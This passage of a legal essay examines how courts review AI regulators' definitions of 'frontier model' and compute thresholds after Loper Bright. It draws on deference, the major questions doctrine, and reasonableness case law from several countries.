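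Justice Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that section 706 sets no standard of review for questions of law, so a judge who asks whether the agency's reading is reasonable has still decided the question. She also thought many of these questions were really about policy. For example, Congress once ordered the "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" in the Grand Canyon, and somebody had to decide how many sightseeing flights that allowed, which the words alone did not settle. Roberts agreed that Congress can leave such choices to agencies, but would not presume it had done so just because its words were unclear.

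The change matters particularly for technology, because under *Chevron* an agency could revise its reading as circumstances changed. It could also depart from a court's earlier reading unless that court had found the statute unambiguous. Roberts held that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it. "Frontier" might have a fixed meaning that covers different models each year, but a regulator that wants to move a compute threshold would be much safer with an express power to do so.

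### How a court now decides

Courts have not settled on a standard procedure since *Loper Bright*, but *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) reconstructs one from the decisions so far. A judge first checks for a precedent. *Loper Bright* left in place earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron*, and a challenger cannot reopen one merely because the court deferred to the agency. Precedent will rarely help an AI regulator, because its statute will be too new to have any.

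The judge then asks whether the text has only one fair meaning. This is very close to *Chevron*'s first step, and it fits awkwardly with *Loper Bright*, since Roberts complained that judges had never agreed on what counts as ambiguous. Lower courts still treat clarity as a separate question, although in theory a clear text is just one whose best reading is easy to find.

If the text is unclear, the judge looks for its best reading, which may be that Congress gave the agency discretion. The judge must then determine the limits of that discretion and check that the agency stayed within them. The judge reviews whether the agency chose sensibly within those limits under the much more lenient arbitrary-and-capricious standard.

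If Congress gave the agency no discretion, the judge chooses the best reading of the statute, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades. Lawyers call this *Skidmore* respect, after *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944). The weight of the agency's view depends on how thoroughly it considered the question, how well it reasoned and whether it has been consistent. A reading carries more weight if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. An AI regulator's definition would therefore carry more weight if it were based on published capability tests, and much less if the regulator had reversed its position after an election. Some judges would count the reversal against the regulator.

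Goodwin and Holm found that judges disagree about when to apply *Skidmore*. Some treat it as optional, others want a special reason to apply it, such as technical expertise, and a few seem to think they must consider it in every case.

### How Congress gives discretion

*Loper Bright* describes three ways Congress can give an agency discretion. First, it can expressly let the agency define a term. One statute requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines that term by regulation. Second, Congress can let an agency "fill up the details" of a statutory scheme, a phrase from an 1825 case. Third, it can use a flexible word such as "reasonable" or "appropriate", as in the Clean Air Act, which tells the EPA to regulate certain emissions from power plants if the agency finds regulation "appropriate and necessary".

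An express power to define a term is the safest of these for the regulator, but it covers only that term. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on such a power in *Americare Healthcare Services* in April 2026. Federal law exempts workers who provide "companionship services" to people unable to care for themselves from some wage protections, and lets the Labor Department define the exemption's terms. The department's regulation lets the client or the client's family use the exemption, but not an outside company that employs the worker. All three judges upheld the regulation, because the Supreme Court had held in 2007 that the department's power lets it decide whether the exemption covers workers employed by outside companies.

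Judge Bush wrote separately to explain why he would otherwise have struck down the regulation. He reasoned that the department could define terms about the worker and the services, but its regulation depended on who the employer was (Walker and Corcoran, 2026, *A Bright Spot for Lawyers Seeking to Build on 'Loper Bright'*). Britain's legal-aid residence test failed for a similar reason, because the power covered kinds of service but the order excluded kinds of people. On Bush's approach, a power to define "frontier model" might not let a regulator include every model made by a company with revenue above $500 million, because that would define a kind of developer.

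A flexible word such as "appropriate" gives the agency a wider choice with less certain limits. It allows the EPA to weigh many considerations, but in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) the Supreme Court held that the agency could not ignore cost altogether. "Fill up the details" is the hardest category to apply, because a lawyer could describe almost any general rule-making clause that way.

### From small motors to frontier models

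A 2011 case about small electric motors shows what an agency loses without deference. The Energy Department counted motors of up to three horsepower as small, while the manufacturers' association drew the line at one. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the court upheld the department's definition because it found the statute ambiguous and the definition reasonable. The court did not have to decide whether a two-horsepower motor was best described as small.

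That rule is probably still safe, because the 2011 decision upholding it is a precedent. If the department made the rule for the first time today, it would argue that a power to set standards for small motors implies a power to decide which motors are small. If the judge agreed, the department would again need only a reasonable definition. Otherwise the judge would choose between the department's definition and the association's according to which fitted the statute better, even if both were reasonable.

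Suppose Congress passes a statute based on the May 2024 version of California's SB 1047. It covers any model trained with enough compute that people "could reasonably" expect it to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The statute does not specify who works out the equivalent amount of compute in later years. In 2028 a regulator, citing advances in algorithms, sets the figure at 2 × 10^25. A developer that used 3 × 10^25 operations sues.

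Under *Chevron* the regulator would probably have won if it had followed notice and comment and could defend the figure as reasonable. Now it would first have to argue that the statute implied a power to set a figure. The word "reasonably" gives that argument limited support, because it refers to what an informed person would expect of a model, not to the regulator's judgement. If the argument failed, the regulator's benchmark results could still persuade a judge, since they are the kind of factual evidence that carries weight under *Skidmore*. But the developer could reply that nobody would have expected its own model, trained by an inefficient method, to match the 2024 standard, and the regulation would then be little more than the regulator's prediction of what courts will decide.

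If the statute used the term "frontier model" without defining it, a judge would have even less guidance. The judge could decide whether the developer's model was at the frontier without choosing a number, and other developers would have to guess from that result how the next case would be decided. If the act added "as the regulator defines by regulation", however, the regulator could set a number, and the court would ask whether "frontier" can have that meaning and whether the regulator had explained its choice.

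Kagan used AI as an example in her *Loper Bright* dissent, warning that courts would "play a commanding role" in answering questions such as what rules will constrain its development. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that she probably overstated the effect on AI, because Congress can still expressly tell an agency to define a term. This is correct, but Congress has to know which terms will cause trouble. An act might let the regulator define "frontier model" but not "developer", because the meaning of "developer" seems obvious. It is less clear who the developer is when one company trains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third runs it. The paper also predicts that some agencies will regulate more cautiously to avoid lawsuits, and courts will not review the rules those agencies decide not to make.

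### The first 91 cases

Goodwin and Holm's June 2026 paper includes the most useful count so far of how agencies have fared. Agencies won 52 (57%) of the 91 lower-court decisions it covers, which date from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. Goodwin and Holm counted a win whenever the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute, even though a few of those rules then failed for other reasons. They published the paper for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that supports stronger regulation, and wrote it partly to help advocates plan their arguments.

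| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier precedent settled it | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The text was clear | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Congress had given the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 | 55% |

The paper prints 19% for the cases where the text was clear, but four wins out of 19 is 21%.

For comparison, Goodwin and Holm cite a 2017 study by the law professors Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, who found that agencies won about 77% of cases under *Chevron* and 56% under *Skidmore*. Agencies may well be losing more often now, but these figures cannot show that *Loper Bright* is the cause. The 77% covers only cases in which judges applied *Chevron*, while Goodwin and Holm's count mixes several kinds of cases, and they do not explain how they found the 91 they counted. The presidency also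 changed hands during the 14 months, and agencies and challengers may have changed which cases they were willing to fight.

The differences between the rows are even harder to interpret, because judges choose the category as part of deciding the case. A judge who thinks an agency is plainly wrong will tend to call the text clear, while one who is comfortable with the rule may be more willing to find that Congress gave the agency discretion. The perfect record in the first row is close to automatic, since *Loper Bright* protects precedents that agencies won. Goodwin and Holm advise agencies to argue that their statutes are ambiguous, because agencies do better once a court accepts this. But agencies may do better in those cases because the judges were already inclined to uphold the rule.

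The count is better evidence of what judges are doing. They found discretion in only 18 of the 91 cases, so this exception has not become the norm. In the 49 cases where the court chose the best reading itself, agencies won eight of the 15 in which judges used *Skidmore*'s factors and 19 of the other 34, almost the same rate. These numbers are too small to show that *Skidmore* makes no difference, but an AI regulator should not rely on it to get a doubtful definition upheld. Some of the disputes concerned terms that judges know well, such as "crime of child abuse", and judges may be more willing to listen to an agency about training compute.

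### Whether discretion can be implied

In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that every ambiguity in a statute gives an agency discretion. It did not decide whether Congress can ever give discretion without saying so, and lawyers now disagree about this more than about anything else in the judgment.

Matthew Stephenson, a Harvard law professor, thinks Congress can implicitly leave an agency to decide what an imprecise term covers. He relies on two Supreme Court cases from the 1940s. In *Gray v. Powell* (1941) the Court accepted an agency's decision that a railroad that burned coal and had arrangements with several mines was not a "producer" of coal. In *NLRB v. Hearst Publications* (1944) it accepted a labour board's decision that adult newsboys were "employees". Stephenson derives from these cases a presumption that Congress has left the decision to the agency if the agency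 cannot do its job without applying the term to particular situations. He thinks a court should then uphold any reasonable decision.

He would still leave abstract questions of interpretation to the courts. He would not defer to an informal statement, or on a question so important that Congress must have had its own view. His approach suits technical thresholds well, because legal analysis cannot determine whether a frontier model begins at 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

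The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Can There Still Be "Implicit Delegation After Loper Bright"?* (2026) sets out Stephenson's argument and rejects it. Ryan Mulvey, who wrote the paper and was counsel in the *Loper Bright* litigation, argues that Stephenson's approach would bring back *Chevron* under another name, since an imprecise term is much the same as an ambiguous one. He also doubts that *Gray* and *Hearst* ever formed a consistent doctrine, and notes that in both cases the courts had found that Congress delegated the decision. Roberts had made a similar point, that in both cases applying the term was closely tied to finding the facts.

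Some judges require an express grant of discretion even when a statute uses flexible words. In *Moctezuma-Reyes v. Garland* (2024), Judge Thapar of the Sixth Circuit wrote that a word like "appropriate" gives an agency discretion only if the statute also refers to what the agency "finds" or to its "judgment". He noted that the statutes *Loper Bright* cited as examples all contain such language. The words "the Under Secretary determines" in the July FRONTIER bill, which weaken its criteria for changing a threshold, would probably satisfy him. Mulvey quotes Thapar with approval but treats words such as "reasonable" as giving flexibility by themselves, so critics of implied delegation do not fully agree on what counts as express.

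A related dispute concerns clauses that let an agency make whatever rules are "necessary" to carry out a statute. Hickman and Wildermuth, in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright* (2025), argue that judges should focus on the words that grant the power. They would apply the more lenient review to rules made under a specific grant, or under a hybrid of specific and general grants. For rules that rest only on a general or "housekeeping" clause, judges would decide the statute's meaning independently, perhaps with help from *Skidmore*.

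Judge Bush went further in *Americare*. He thought a general clause gives no discretion to interpret the statute, and suggested that it may authorise only procedural rules and statements of the agency's views, not substantive rules. A federal court in Texas had relied on a similar distinction in 2024 when it struck down the Federal Trade Commission's ban on non-compete agreements. Walker and Corcoran, who represent companies that challenge agencies, recommend that other challengers develop the argument.

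The choice between these views could decide an AI case. An act might impose safety duties on "frontier models" without defining them and let a regulator "make such rules as are necessary to carry out this Act". Suppose the regulator then sets a threshold of 10^26 operations after notice and comment. Stephenson would probably have the court ask only whether the figure was reasonable, unless the stakes were extraordinary. Hickman and Wildermuth would have the judge decide independently what a frontier model is. On Bush's view, the threshold might not be binding at all.

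The Supreme Court has not settled this, and its opinion in *Loper Bright* supports both sides. The phrase "fill up the details" seems to describe a general rule-making clause, but Roberts gave modern examples for the other two categories and cited only the 1825 case for this one. Stephenson's approach would work better for technical rules, but this Court seems unlikely to adopt a presumption so close to the one it has just abolished. A drafter can avoid the argument by attaching the rule-making power to the term the regulator will need to define.

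### The major questions doctrine

If a rule is important enough, the agency may also have to satisfy the major questions doctrine, which requires clear wording from Congress. The Supreme Court first used the name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act let the EPA set power-plant emission limits based on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency argued that this system could include shifting electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources across the country. The Court accepted that the word "system" could literally cover such a plan, but held that Congress would not have delegated so large a decision in such vague terms.

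The Court had reasoned similarly a few months earlier, when it held that a power to ensure safe workplaces did not let the government impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million workers. In 2023 it held that a power to "waive or modify" student-aid rules did not extend to cancelling $430 billion of debt. In each case the government's reading of the words was plausible, but the Court thought it too convenient.

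In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs by six votes to three. The government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the statute. Roberts, writing for all six on this point, noted that the statute's long list of powers does not mention tariffs or duties, and that Congress normally names them when it delegates the power to impose them. The government could not name another statute in which "regulate" included a power to tax. The same clause also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional.

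Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, but only Gorsuch and Barrett joined him in doing so. It mattered to them that no president had used the statute for tariffs in its half-century, and that the government itself put the economic effects in the trillions of dollars. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito would have upheld the tariffs.

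Ronald Levin, a law professor, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) that the doctrine now looks weaker. Nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests that he would have reached a different result without it. Barrett wrote that the version she supports is just an application of ordinary interpretation, which leaves it little separate effect. Levin may be right about Barrett, but the doctrine has more support than the three votes it received in the tariff case. The dissenters had all joined the majority in *West Virginia*, and Kavanaugh objected to applying the doctrine to foreign affairs. They could well apply it to a domestic AI rule.

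### When an AI rule would raise a major question

To decide whether a question is major, the Supreme Court looks at the economic and political stakes, whether the agency has used the power this way before, and how well the words of the statute fit the power claimed. It has never set a numerical threshold. Requiring a dozen developers to file a safety report would be unlikely to raise a major question, but barring them from releasing a model without a licence very well might, even if the paperwork cost them little, because it could hold back a whole industry.

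The doctrine most threatens a regulator that adapts an old statute. The Federal Trade Commission has power to act against unfair and deceptive business practices. If it used that power to require a licence for every frontier model, a court would see a novel claim, large stakes and a statute that does not mention AI. Mark and Scher, who favour government approval of AI models before release, accept that the doctrine means Congress would have to pass new legislation first. They also suggested in 2025 that emergency powers might let the government restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency. Roberts's opinion in the tariff case rejected any exception for emergency statutes, which makes this less likely, though only three justices supported that part of the opinion.

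An act written for AI is much less vulnerable to the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation. A regulator can make a hugely important decision if Congress plainly gave it that decision. A challenger would then have to argue that the delegation was unconstitutional, which is a separate and harder argument. If the July FRONTIER bill had become law, a developer could not have used the doctrine to challenge the power to raise the compute threshold, because the bill expressly granted it.

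*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a harder case. A statute requires licences for frontier models and directs a Commerce Department bureau to define and regularly update "the set of technical conditions" that identify them. For ten years the bureau uses a compute threshold. Then a new kind of AI system reaches the same capabilities with very little compute, and the bureau adds a capability test to cover it. A sceptical court might see the change as a large new licensing scheme that Congress never clearly approved.

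The bureau should win that case. Congress told it to update the conditions, and it would be strange if it could not respond to the first major change in the technology. But the result would be uncertain, because "technical conditions" does not clearly include the results of a capability test. Adding "including measured capabilities" would remove most of the doubt.

Using a power early also helps a regulator defend it later. The lack of any earlier tariffs under the statute counted against President Trump because the statute was nearly fifty years old. A similar lack of past use would mean little for an AI act passed two years ago. If the bureau had used capability tests from the start, even for a handful of models, a challenger would find it much harder to argue ten years later that they were a new kind of power.

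## Whether a rule is reasonable, from by-laws to technical standards

A rule can be within the regulator's power and still be so unfair, or so badly reasoned, that a court strikes it down. English judges developed the oldest tests in disputes over street singing and Sunday cinema. The tests were lenient, partly because elected councils had made the rules. An AI regulator is unelected, and its rules depend on evidence more than a ban on singing does. Judges should be as slow to overrule its choices as a council's, but they have good reason to demand a fuller explanation.

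### Singing within fifty yards of a house

In the 1890s Kent County Council made a by-law that banned people from singing or playing music in a public place within 50 yards of a house once a constable or resident had asked them to stop. A man who carried on singing a hymn was penalised and argued that the by-law was unreasonable. The Queen's Bench Division rejected his argument in *Kruse v Johnson* (1898). Lord Russell, the Lord Chief Justice, said that a by-law could be unreasonable if it treated different classes of people unequally, was manifestly unjust, showed bad faith, or interfered with people's rights so oppressively or pointlessly that no reasonable person could justify it. Parliament could not have meant to authorise such a by-law, so he treated it as ultra vires.

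He added that a by-law is not unreasonable merely because a judge thinks it goes too far or lacks an exception. Judges had recently been stricter in *Strickland v Hayes* (1896), where they struck down a by-law against obscene songs, made under the same section of the same statute as Kent's, partly because it applied even if the singer annoyed no one. Kent's by-law did not require annoyance either. Justice Mathew, who dissented in *Kruse*, thought a by-law also had to be certain. An AI developer would probably agree with him, because it has to know which rules will apply before it pays for a training run.

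Lord Russell's leniency depended on who had made the by-law. Most of the earlier cases concerned railway and dock companies, which had power to make by-laws but operated for profit. He thought courts should watch such companies jealously in case they used the power at the public's expense. A county council, however, represented the public and acted under safeguards, including the government's power to disallow its by-laws. Judges should therefore interpret its by-laws "benevolently" and assume that it would apply them sensibly. Residents who disliked a by-law could also vote for different councillors.

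### From Sunday cinemas to street preachers

The best-known version of the test comes from the Court of Appeal's decision in *Associated Provincial Picture Houses Ltd v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947). The case concerned a licence condition, but judges have since applied the test to by-laws and much else. Wednesbury's council let a cinema open on Sundays provided it admitted no child under 15, even with a parent. The statute allowed the council to impose whatever conditions it thought fit, but the cinema's owners argued that this one was unreasonable.

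Lord Greene held that a judge should first check whether the council had considered everything the statute required and ignored everything irrelevant. If it had, the court could intervene only when the decision was "so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could ever have come to it". His example of an absurd decision was dismissing a teacher for having red hair. The council won easily because children's welfare was plainly relevant and sincere people disagreed about whether children should watch films on Sundays.

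Greene trusted the council because of its knowledge and experience and, unlike Lord Russell, did not mention that voters had elected it. A specialist AI regulator can claim the same kind of trust, probably with more justification. But Greene also stressed that the statute put no express limit on the conditions the council could impose. An AI statute that lists criteria gives a judge more to check at the first stage, before considering absurdity.

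A council can impose very unequal burdens without failing this test. In 2009 the district of North Cowichan, in British Columbia, taxed heavy industry at $43.35 per $1,000 of assessed value and homes at $2.14, a ratio of about 20 to 1. This was the highest ratio in the province, where a statute had fixed it at 3.4 to 1 until 1984. Catalyst, which ran a paper mill, argued that its tax should bear some relation to the municipal services it used. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected that argument in *Catalyst Paper Corp. v. North Cowichan (District)* (2012). Chief Justice McLachlin held that the act let municipalities impose a tax that did not match the cost of any service and vary the rate between kinds of property. A by-law fails only if no reasonable body could have adopted it after considering the wide range of factors open to elected councillors.

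Catalyst also complained that the council had given no formal reasons. The Supreme Court of Canada replied that councils do not have to give any, and that everyone knew the reasons for this by-law anyway. Not requiring reasons is sensible for a body that debates in public and faces elections, but it would be a poor rule for a regulator that sets a compute threshold after testing models in private.

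In *Attorney-General (SA) v Corporation of the City of Adelaide* (2013), the High Court of Australia considered a more sensitive by-law, which banned preaching, canvassing, haranguing or handing out leaflets on a road in Adelaide without the council's permission. There were exceptions for a Speakers' Corner and for some election material. Caleb and Samuel Corneloup, members of a group called Street Church, wanted to preach in Rundle Mall, a pedestrian shopping street, but a majority of the court upheld the by-law.

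Chief Justice French, whose reasons Legitquest reproduces, traced the Australian test's development from *Kruse*. If an act grants a power for a purpose, a judge asks whether the rule is capable of being a reasonably proportionate way to achieve that purpose. This is somewhat stricter than asking whether the rule is absurd, because it requires a rational connection between the rule and its purpose, but it still leaves the choice to the rule-maker. French was wary of comparing the by-law with a narrower one based on times, places or distances, because courts cannot easily judge what each would cost to enforce. For rules that burden political communication, however, the judge must decide whether the restriction actually is reasonably appropriate. An Australian rule about what chatbots may tell voters would face that closer examination, but one about data-centre security would not.

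French also doubted whether Lord Russell's special respect for elected bodies would necessarily affect a by-law's validity today. Australian judges had already applied much the same test to an unelected body. In *Clements v Bull*, which French discussed, the commissioners who managed Melbourne's harbour had banned anyone from addressing a meeting within the port without their consent. The High Court struck down the ban, which would have covered a meeting in a private house on port land, whatever its subject. Canadian courts have gone further since *Auer* and now use the same reasonableness standard for national regulations and by-laws.

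By-laws can be technical too. An Irish district council once required fairground swings and roundabouts to stand at least 20 yards from the road, behind a wall at least 14 inches thick and four feet high. The court in *Enniscorthy Urban District Council, Appellants; Field, Respondent* (vLex) held the by-law unreasonable because it demanded an expensive permanent structure to guard against a temporary danger. The judges compared the burden with the problem, which they could do without knowing anything about the strength of walls. This is often the easiest way for a judge to test a technical rule.

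### Seat belts, nuclear waste and ozone

American courts examine a regulator's reasoning more closely. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Veh. Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Ins* (1983). A 1966 act required the Secretary of Transportation to set car-safety standards that were practicable, met the need for safety and were "stated in objective terms". Under a standard issued in 1977, new cars would need either airbags or seat belts that fastened automatically. According to vLex, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had assumed that manufacturers would fit airbags in 60% of cars and automatic belts in the other 40%. By 1981 manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts in almost all new cars, and owners would be able to detach most of those belts easily. The agency decided it could no longer expect much benefit from the requirement and dropped it.

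The facts had changed, so the agency was entitled to reconsider. But it never discussed requiring airbags, even though its concern was that people would detach the belts. All nine justices held that this omission made the decision arbitrary. Five also thought that the agency had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. A driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, but an automatic one keeps working until somebody detaches it, and the agency had not explained why drivers too lazy to fasten a belt would bother to detach one. The other four found its explanation adequate, and Justice Rehnquist added that a new administration may reassess the costs and benefits of its predecessor's rules.

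Under Justice White's opinion, an agency normally acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reaches a view too implausible to attribute to expertise. A judge can identify these faults without deciding which safety device is best. According to a later brief from the U.S. Department of Justice, the Secretary eventually required automatic protection in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986. The same test applies to making and repealing rules, so an AI regulator that raised a threshold to free some models from regulation would have to explain that change as carefully as it would a new rule.

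Less than three weeks before *State Farm*, the Supreme Court had been much more lenient in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste, once sealed underground, would release no radiation. Nobody could know that, but the Court unanimously upheld the assumption. Justice O'Connor wrote that judges should generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

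She relied on more than the Commission's expertise. The Commission had openly discussed the uncertainty. The zero was one figure in a larger table of environmental effects, and the Commission had deliberately overestimated some of the others, for example by assuming that certain gases would all escape before anyone sealed the site. The figure also had a limited purpose, since it did not decide by itself whether any plant received a licence. The Commission won because it had admitted what it did not know and explained why the rule was still sensible, whereas the car-safety agency lost because it had said nothing about an obvious alternative.

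*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) is a stricter and more doubtful decision. The Environmental Protection Agency had planned to make power plants and factories in 23 states cut emissions that caused ozone pollution in other states. It set the controls at the point where further cuts would cost much more and achieve little. Other courts then blocked the plan's legal basis in 12 of the states, which produced over 70% of the emissions the plan targeted. Commenters had warned the agency that the best controls might be different if some states dropped out. The agency responded that the plan would still apply to the remaining states, but did not explain why the same controls would still make sense there.

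Five justices suspended the plan while the litigation continued, because the agency had probably not explained itself adequately. Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, said the agency had based its controls on national data about each industry, so the number of states may not have mattered. She also thought the comments had barely raised the point. If Barrett was right, a reasonable plan was suspended because its explanation lacked one paragraph. An AI regulator should therefore answer the question behind a comment even if the commenter has put it badly.

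### One rupee for a dropped call

Indian judges can strike down a rule that is "manifestly arbitrary", meaning capricious or based on no adequate principle. In October 2015 the country's telecoms regulator required mobile companies to credit a caller one rupee for each dropped call, up to three a day, from January 2016. The Supreme Court of India struck down the rule in 2016, in *Cellular Operators Association of India v. Telecom Regulatory Authority of India*. The Delhi High Court had upheld it and declined to resolve a technical dispute about mobile masts because it lacked the expertise.

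One problem was that the regulator already had a rule, which since 2009 had allowed companies to drop an average of 2% of calls a month. The companies challenging the new rule had met that standard, apart from a slight lapse by one of them. The new rule would make them pay for dropped calls even within that allowance. The Attorney General answered that a monthly average can hide terrible service in one area. The argument was a good one, but the Court rejected it because he offered no evidence that this had happened.

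The regulator had not explained its numbers either. It said only that inconvenience was hard to measure, so the compensation would be "notional". The Court pointed out that a call dropped after three or four seconds might cost four or five paise, which made the one-rupee compensation at least twenty times the charge. It could not tell why the regulator had stopped at three calls, or why it compensated the caller but not the person on the other end. The regulator could have defended these choices quite easily. A limit of three calls contains the cost, and one payment per call is simpler than two, but the regulator had to give such reasons when it made the rule.

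The most damaging evidence was the regulator's own technical paper, published four weeks after it made the rule, which attributed an average of 36.9% of dropped calls to consumers. In the Court's view, this destroyed the basis of the rule, the assumption that the company was always at fault. The regulator should have reconsidered the rule before it took effect.

This part of the judgment is less convincing. The regulation defined a call drop as an interruption whose cause was "within the network of the service provider", which seems to exclude calls that consumers cut off themselves. The Attorney General asked the Court to read the rule as applying only where the company was at fault. The Court refused because it thought this would add an exception to the text. A fairer criticism would have been that the regulator had not shown whether companies could tell the two kinds of dropped call apart,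 a question the Court found it unnecessary to decide. The companies also benefited from a constitutional right to carry on a business, which AI developers in many other countries do not have in the same form.

### Rats, dust and manifest error

EU judges usually set aside a scientific assessment only for a manifest error, and they found one in the Commission's treatment of titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint. In a delegated regulation published in 2020, the Commission classified some powder forms of the pigment as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. It followed the opinion of a committee of the European Chemicals Agency. The committee had relied on a study in which rats developed lung tumours after breathing the dust.

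The committee had to decide whether the study was reliable. Too much of almost any dust can overload a rat's lungs, and tumours that appear after extreme overload are weak evidence about the dust itself. The committee estimated the overload from the density of single particles of titanium dioxide. But the particles tend to clump, and the clumps have gaps inside them, so the same weight of dust takes up more of the lung. The overload was therefore worse than the committee had calculated.

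In 2022 the General Court held that leaving this out was a manifest error and annulled the classification. It also held that the classification rules required a substance to have an intrinsic property of causing cancer, which the evidence on overloaded lungs did not establish. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals in August 2025. Manifest error is a demanding standard, and the judges in *Dyson* avoided it by treating the vacuum-cleaner test as a question of power. But a challenger can meet it by showing that the experts left something out of one important step.

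### Why a regulator owes more reasons than a council

Lord Russell gave two reasons for trusting Kent County Council, and only one applies to an AI regulator. The regulator has no shareholders, so nobody need suspect it of making rules for profit, as judges suspected the railway companies of doing. But the public did not elect it and cannot vote it out. French's doubts about *Kruse* and Greene's emphasis on knowledge suggest that election was never essential to deference. The legislature also chose the regulator, not the court, to make these decisions. Judges in the courts discussed here are unelected too, so the regulator's lack of an electoral mandate is a weak reason to prefer a judge's view of AI risk.

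Voters can see that a council has banned singing and decide whether they like it, but neither they nor a judge can easily see whether an expert regulator has misread a set of test results. Justice Stevens, who wrote the *Chevron* opinion, admitted during the deliberations, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, calls this the "capability-accountability trap". A government needs experts to deal with complicated technology, but their expertise makes its decisions harder for outsiders to check. Administrative law has usually responded by requiring a record and reasons, so that judges can check whether a decision is plausible without having to decide whether it is correct.

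That remedy takes a lot of time and work. As Caputo notes, the United States recently took three years to change a single number in its air-quality standard for fine particles. The agency had to deal with 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction, although the statute requires only a "concise general statement". If an AI regulator took three years to set a threshold, the models it had studied would be obsolete by the time it finished. Companies with good lawyers can always find another comment that the agency did not fully answer, and each case they win encourages agencies to write longer explanations.

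Judges also make mistakes about technical subjects. The first published version of Justice Gorsuch's opinion in *Ohio v. EPA* referred five times to nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, instead of nitrogen oxides. The slip didn't affect the result, but it is a reason for judges to be modest about reworking an agency's science. Caputo hopes that AI tools will eventually help courts find the assumptions that matter in a huge record. Close review would then take less work, though a judge who relied on such a tool would need a way to check it.

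The by-law tests suit the policy choices in a technical rule better than its factual claims. Reasonable people differ about how much risk the public should accept and how much safety is worth paying for, as they do about whether children should be admitted to Sunday films. If the act leaves that choice to the regulator, a judge should intervene only if the result is absurd, oppressive or unfair between one group and another. Whether a benchmark predicts what a model can do is a question of fact, for which *State Farm* is a better guide than *Kruse*. The regulator should have to show its evidence and address the obvious alternatives, and the judge should then accept any conclusion that the evidence can reasonably support. *Loper Bright* is consistent with this approach, because it ended deference on the meaning of statutes but not on facts or policy.

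The freedom councils have under *Catalyst* not to explain their by-laws should not extend to an AI regulator at all. Everyone who pays or votes on a tax rate can at least see it, even if the council doesn't explain it. But if a regulator doesn't explain a technical threshold, nobody outside the regulator can tell whether it is based on a hundred tests or a guess.

### A threshold that stands in for risk

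*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that a chain of proxies, such as the one from compute to capability to risk, easily drifts from its original purpose. This is partly because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. If duties begin at 10^26 operations, some developers will find ways to build the same model with slightly fewer.

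A challenger will therefore easily find a harmless model above the threshold and a dangerous one below it. Under *Kruse*, such examples don't make the rule unreasonable, because a rule can be reasonable without every exception a judge would have liked. The rule would be unreasonable if the regulator had no evidence for one of the two steps, or if the threshold had no real relation to danger and simply burdened one group of developers.

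The best defence is a record of how well different thresholds would work. Suppose a regulator tests 40 models and finds that 12 of them give serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. It then compares two possible thresholds:

| Threshold | Dangerous models covered | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 × 10^25 operations | 11 | 1 | 9 |

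The lower threshold covers two more dangerous models, but also six more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how burdensome the duties are and how much harm a missed model could do. The lower figure is easy to justify if the only duty is to file a safety report, but the higher one may be better if covered developers must wait a year for a licence. A court should accept either choice if the regulator explains it. A threshold of 2 × 10^26 would be harder to defend if it missed most of the dangerous models and the regulator chose it only because industry had asked for it.

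The regulator should also explain why it did not use capability tests instead, since they are as obvious an alternative as airbags were in 1981. The usual answer is that nobody can test a model before training it, which is a good reason for duties that apply during training but a poor one for duties that apply only at release. It may be easier to defend a rule that uses compute to determine who must be tested and the test results to determine who needs a licence.

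Other measures can make a threshold more accurate. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) and the size of the training data can serve as backups. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The lower threshold made sense because a small model trained on that data may be dangerous even if it can do little else. The EU's AI Act lets a developer above its threshold argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. A regulator with such a procedure can tell a court that it has dealt with the unusual cases, but it must be willing to grant some requests.

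A regulator also needs to explain briefly why it chose a round number. No evidence will show that 10^26 is better than 9 × 10^25, and a sensible judge would not ask for any. The regulator can say that its tests support any figure between 7 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, and that it chose a round one because developers already use it. The Indian regulator did not give even that much explanation for choosing one rupee and three calls.

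### A benchmark of doubtful validity

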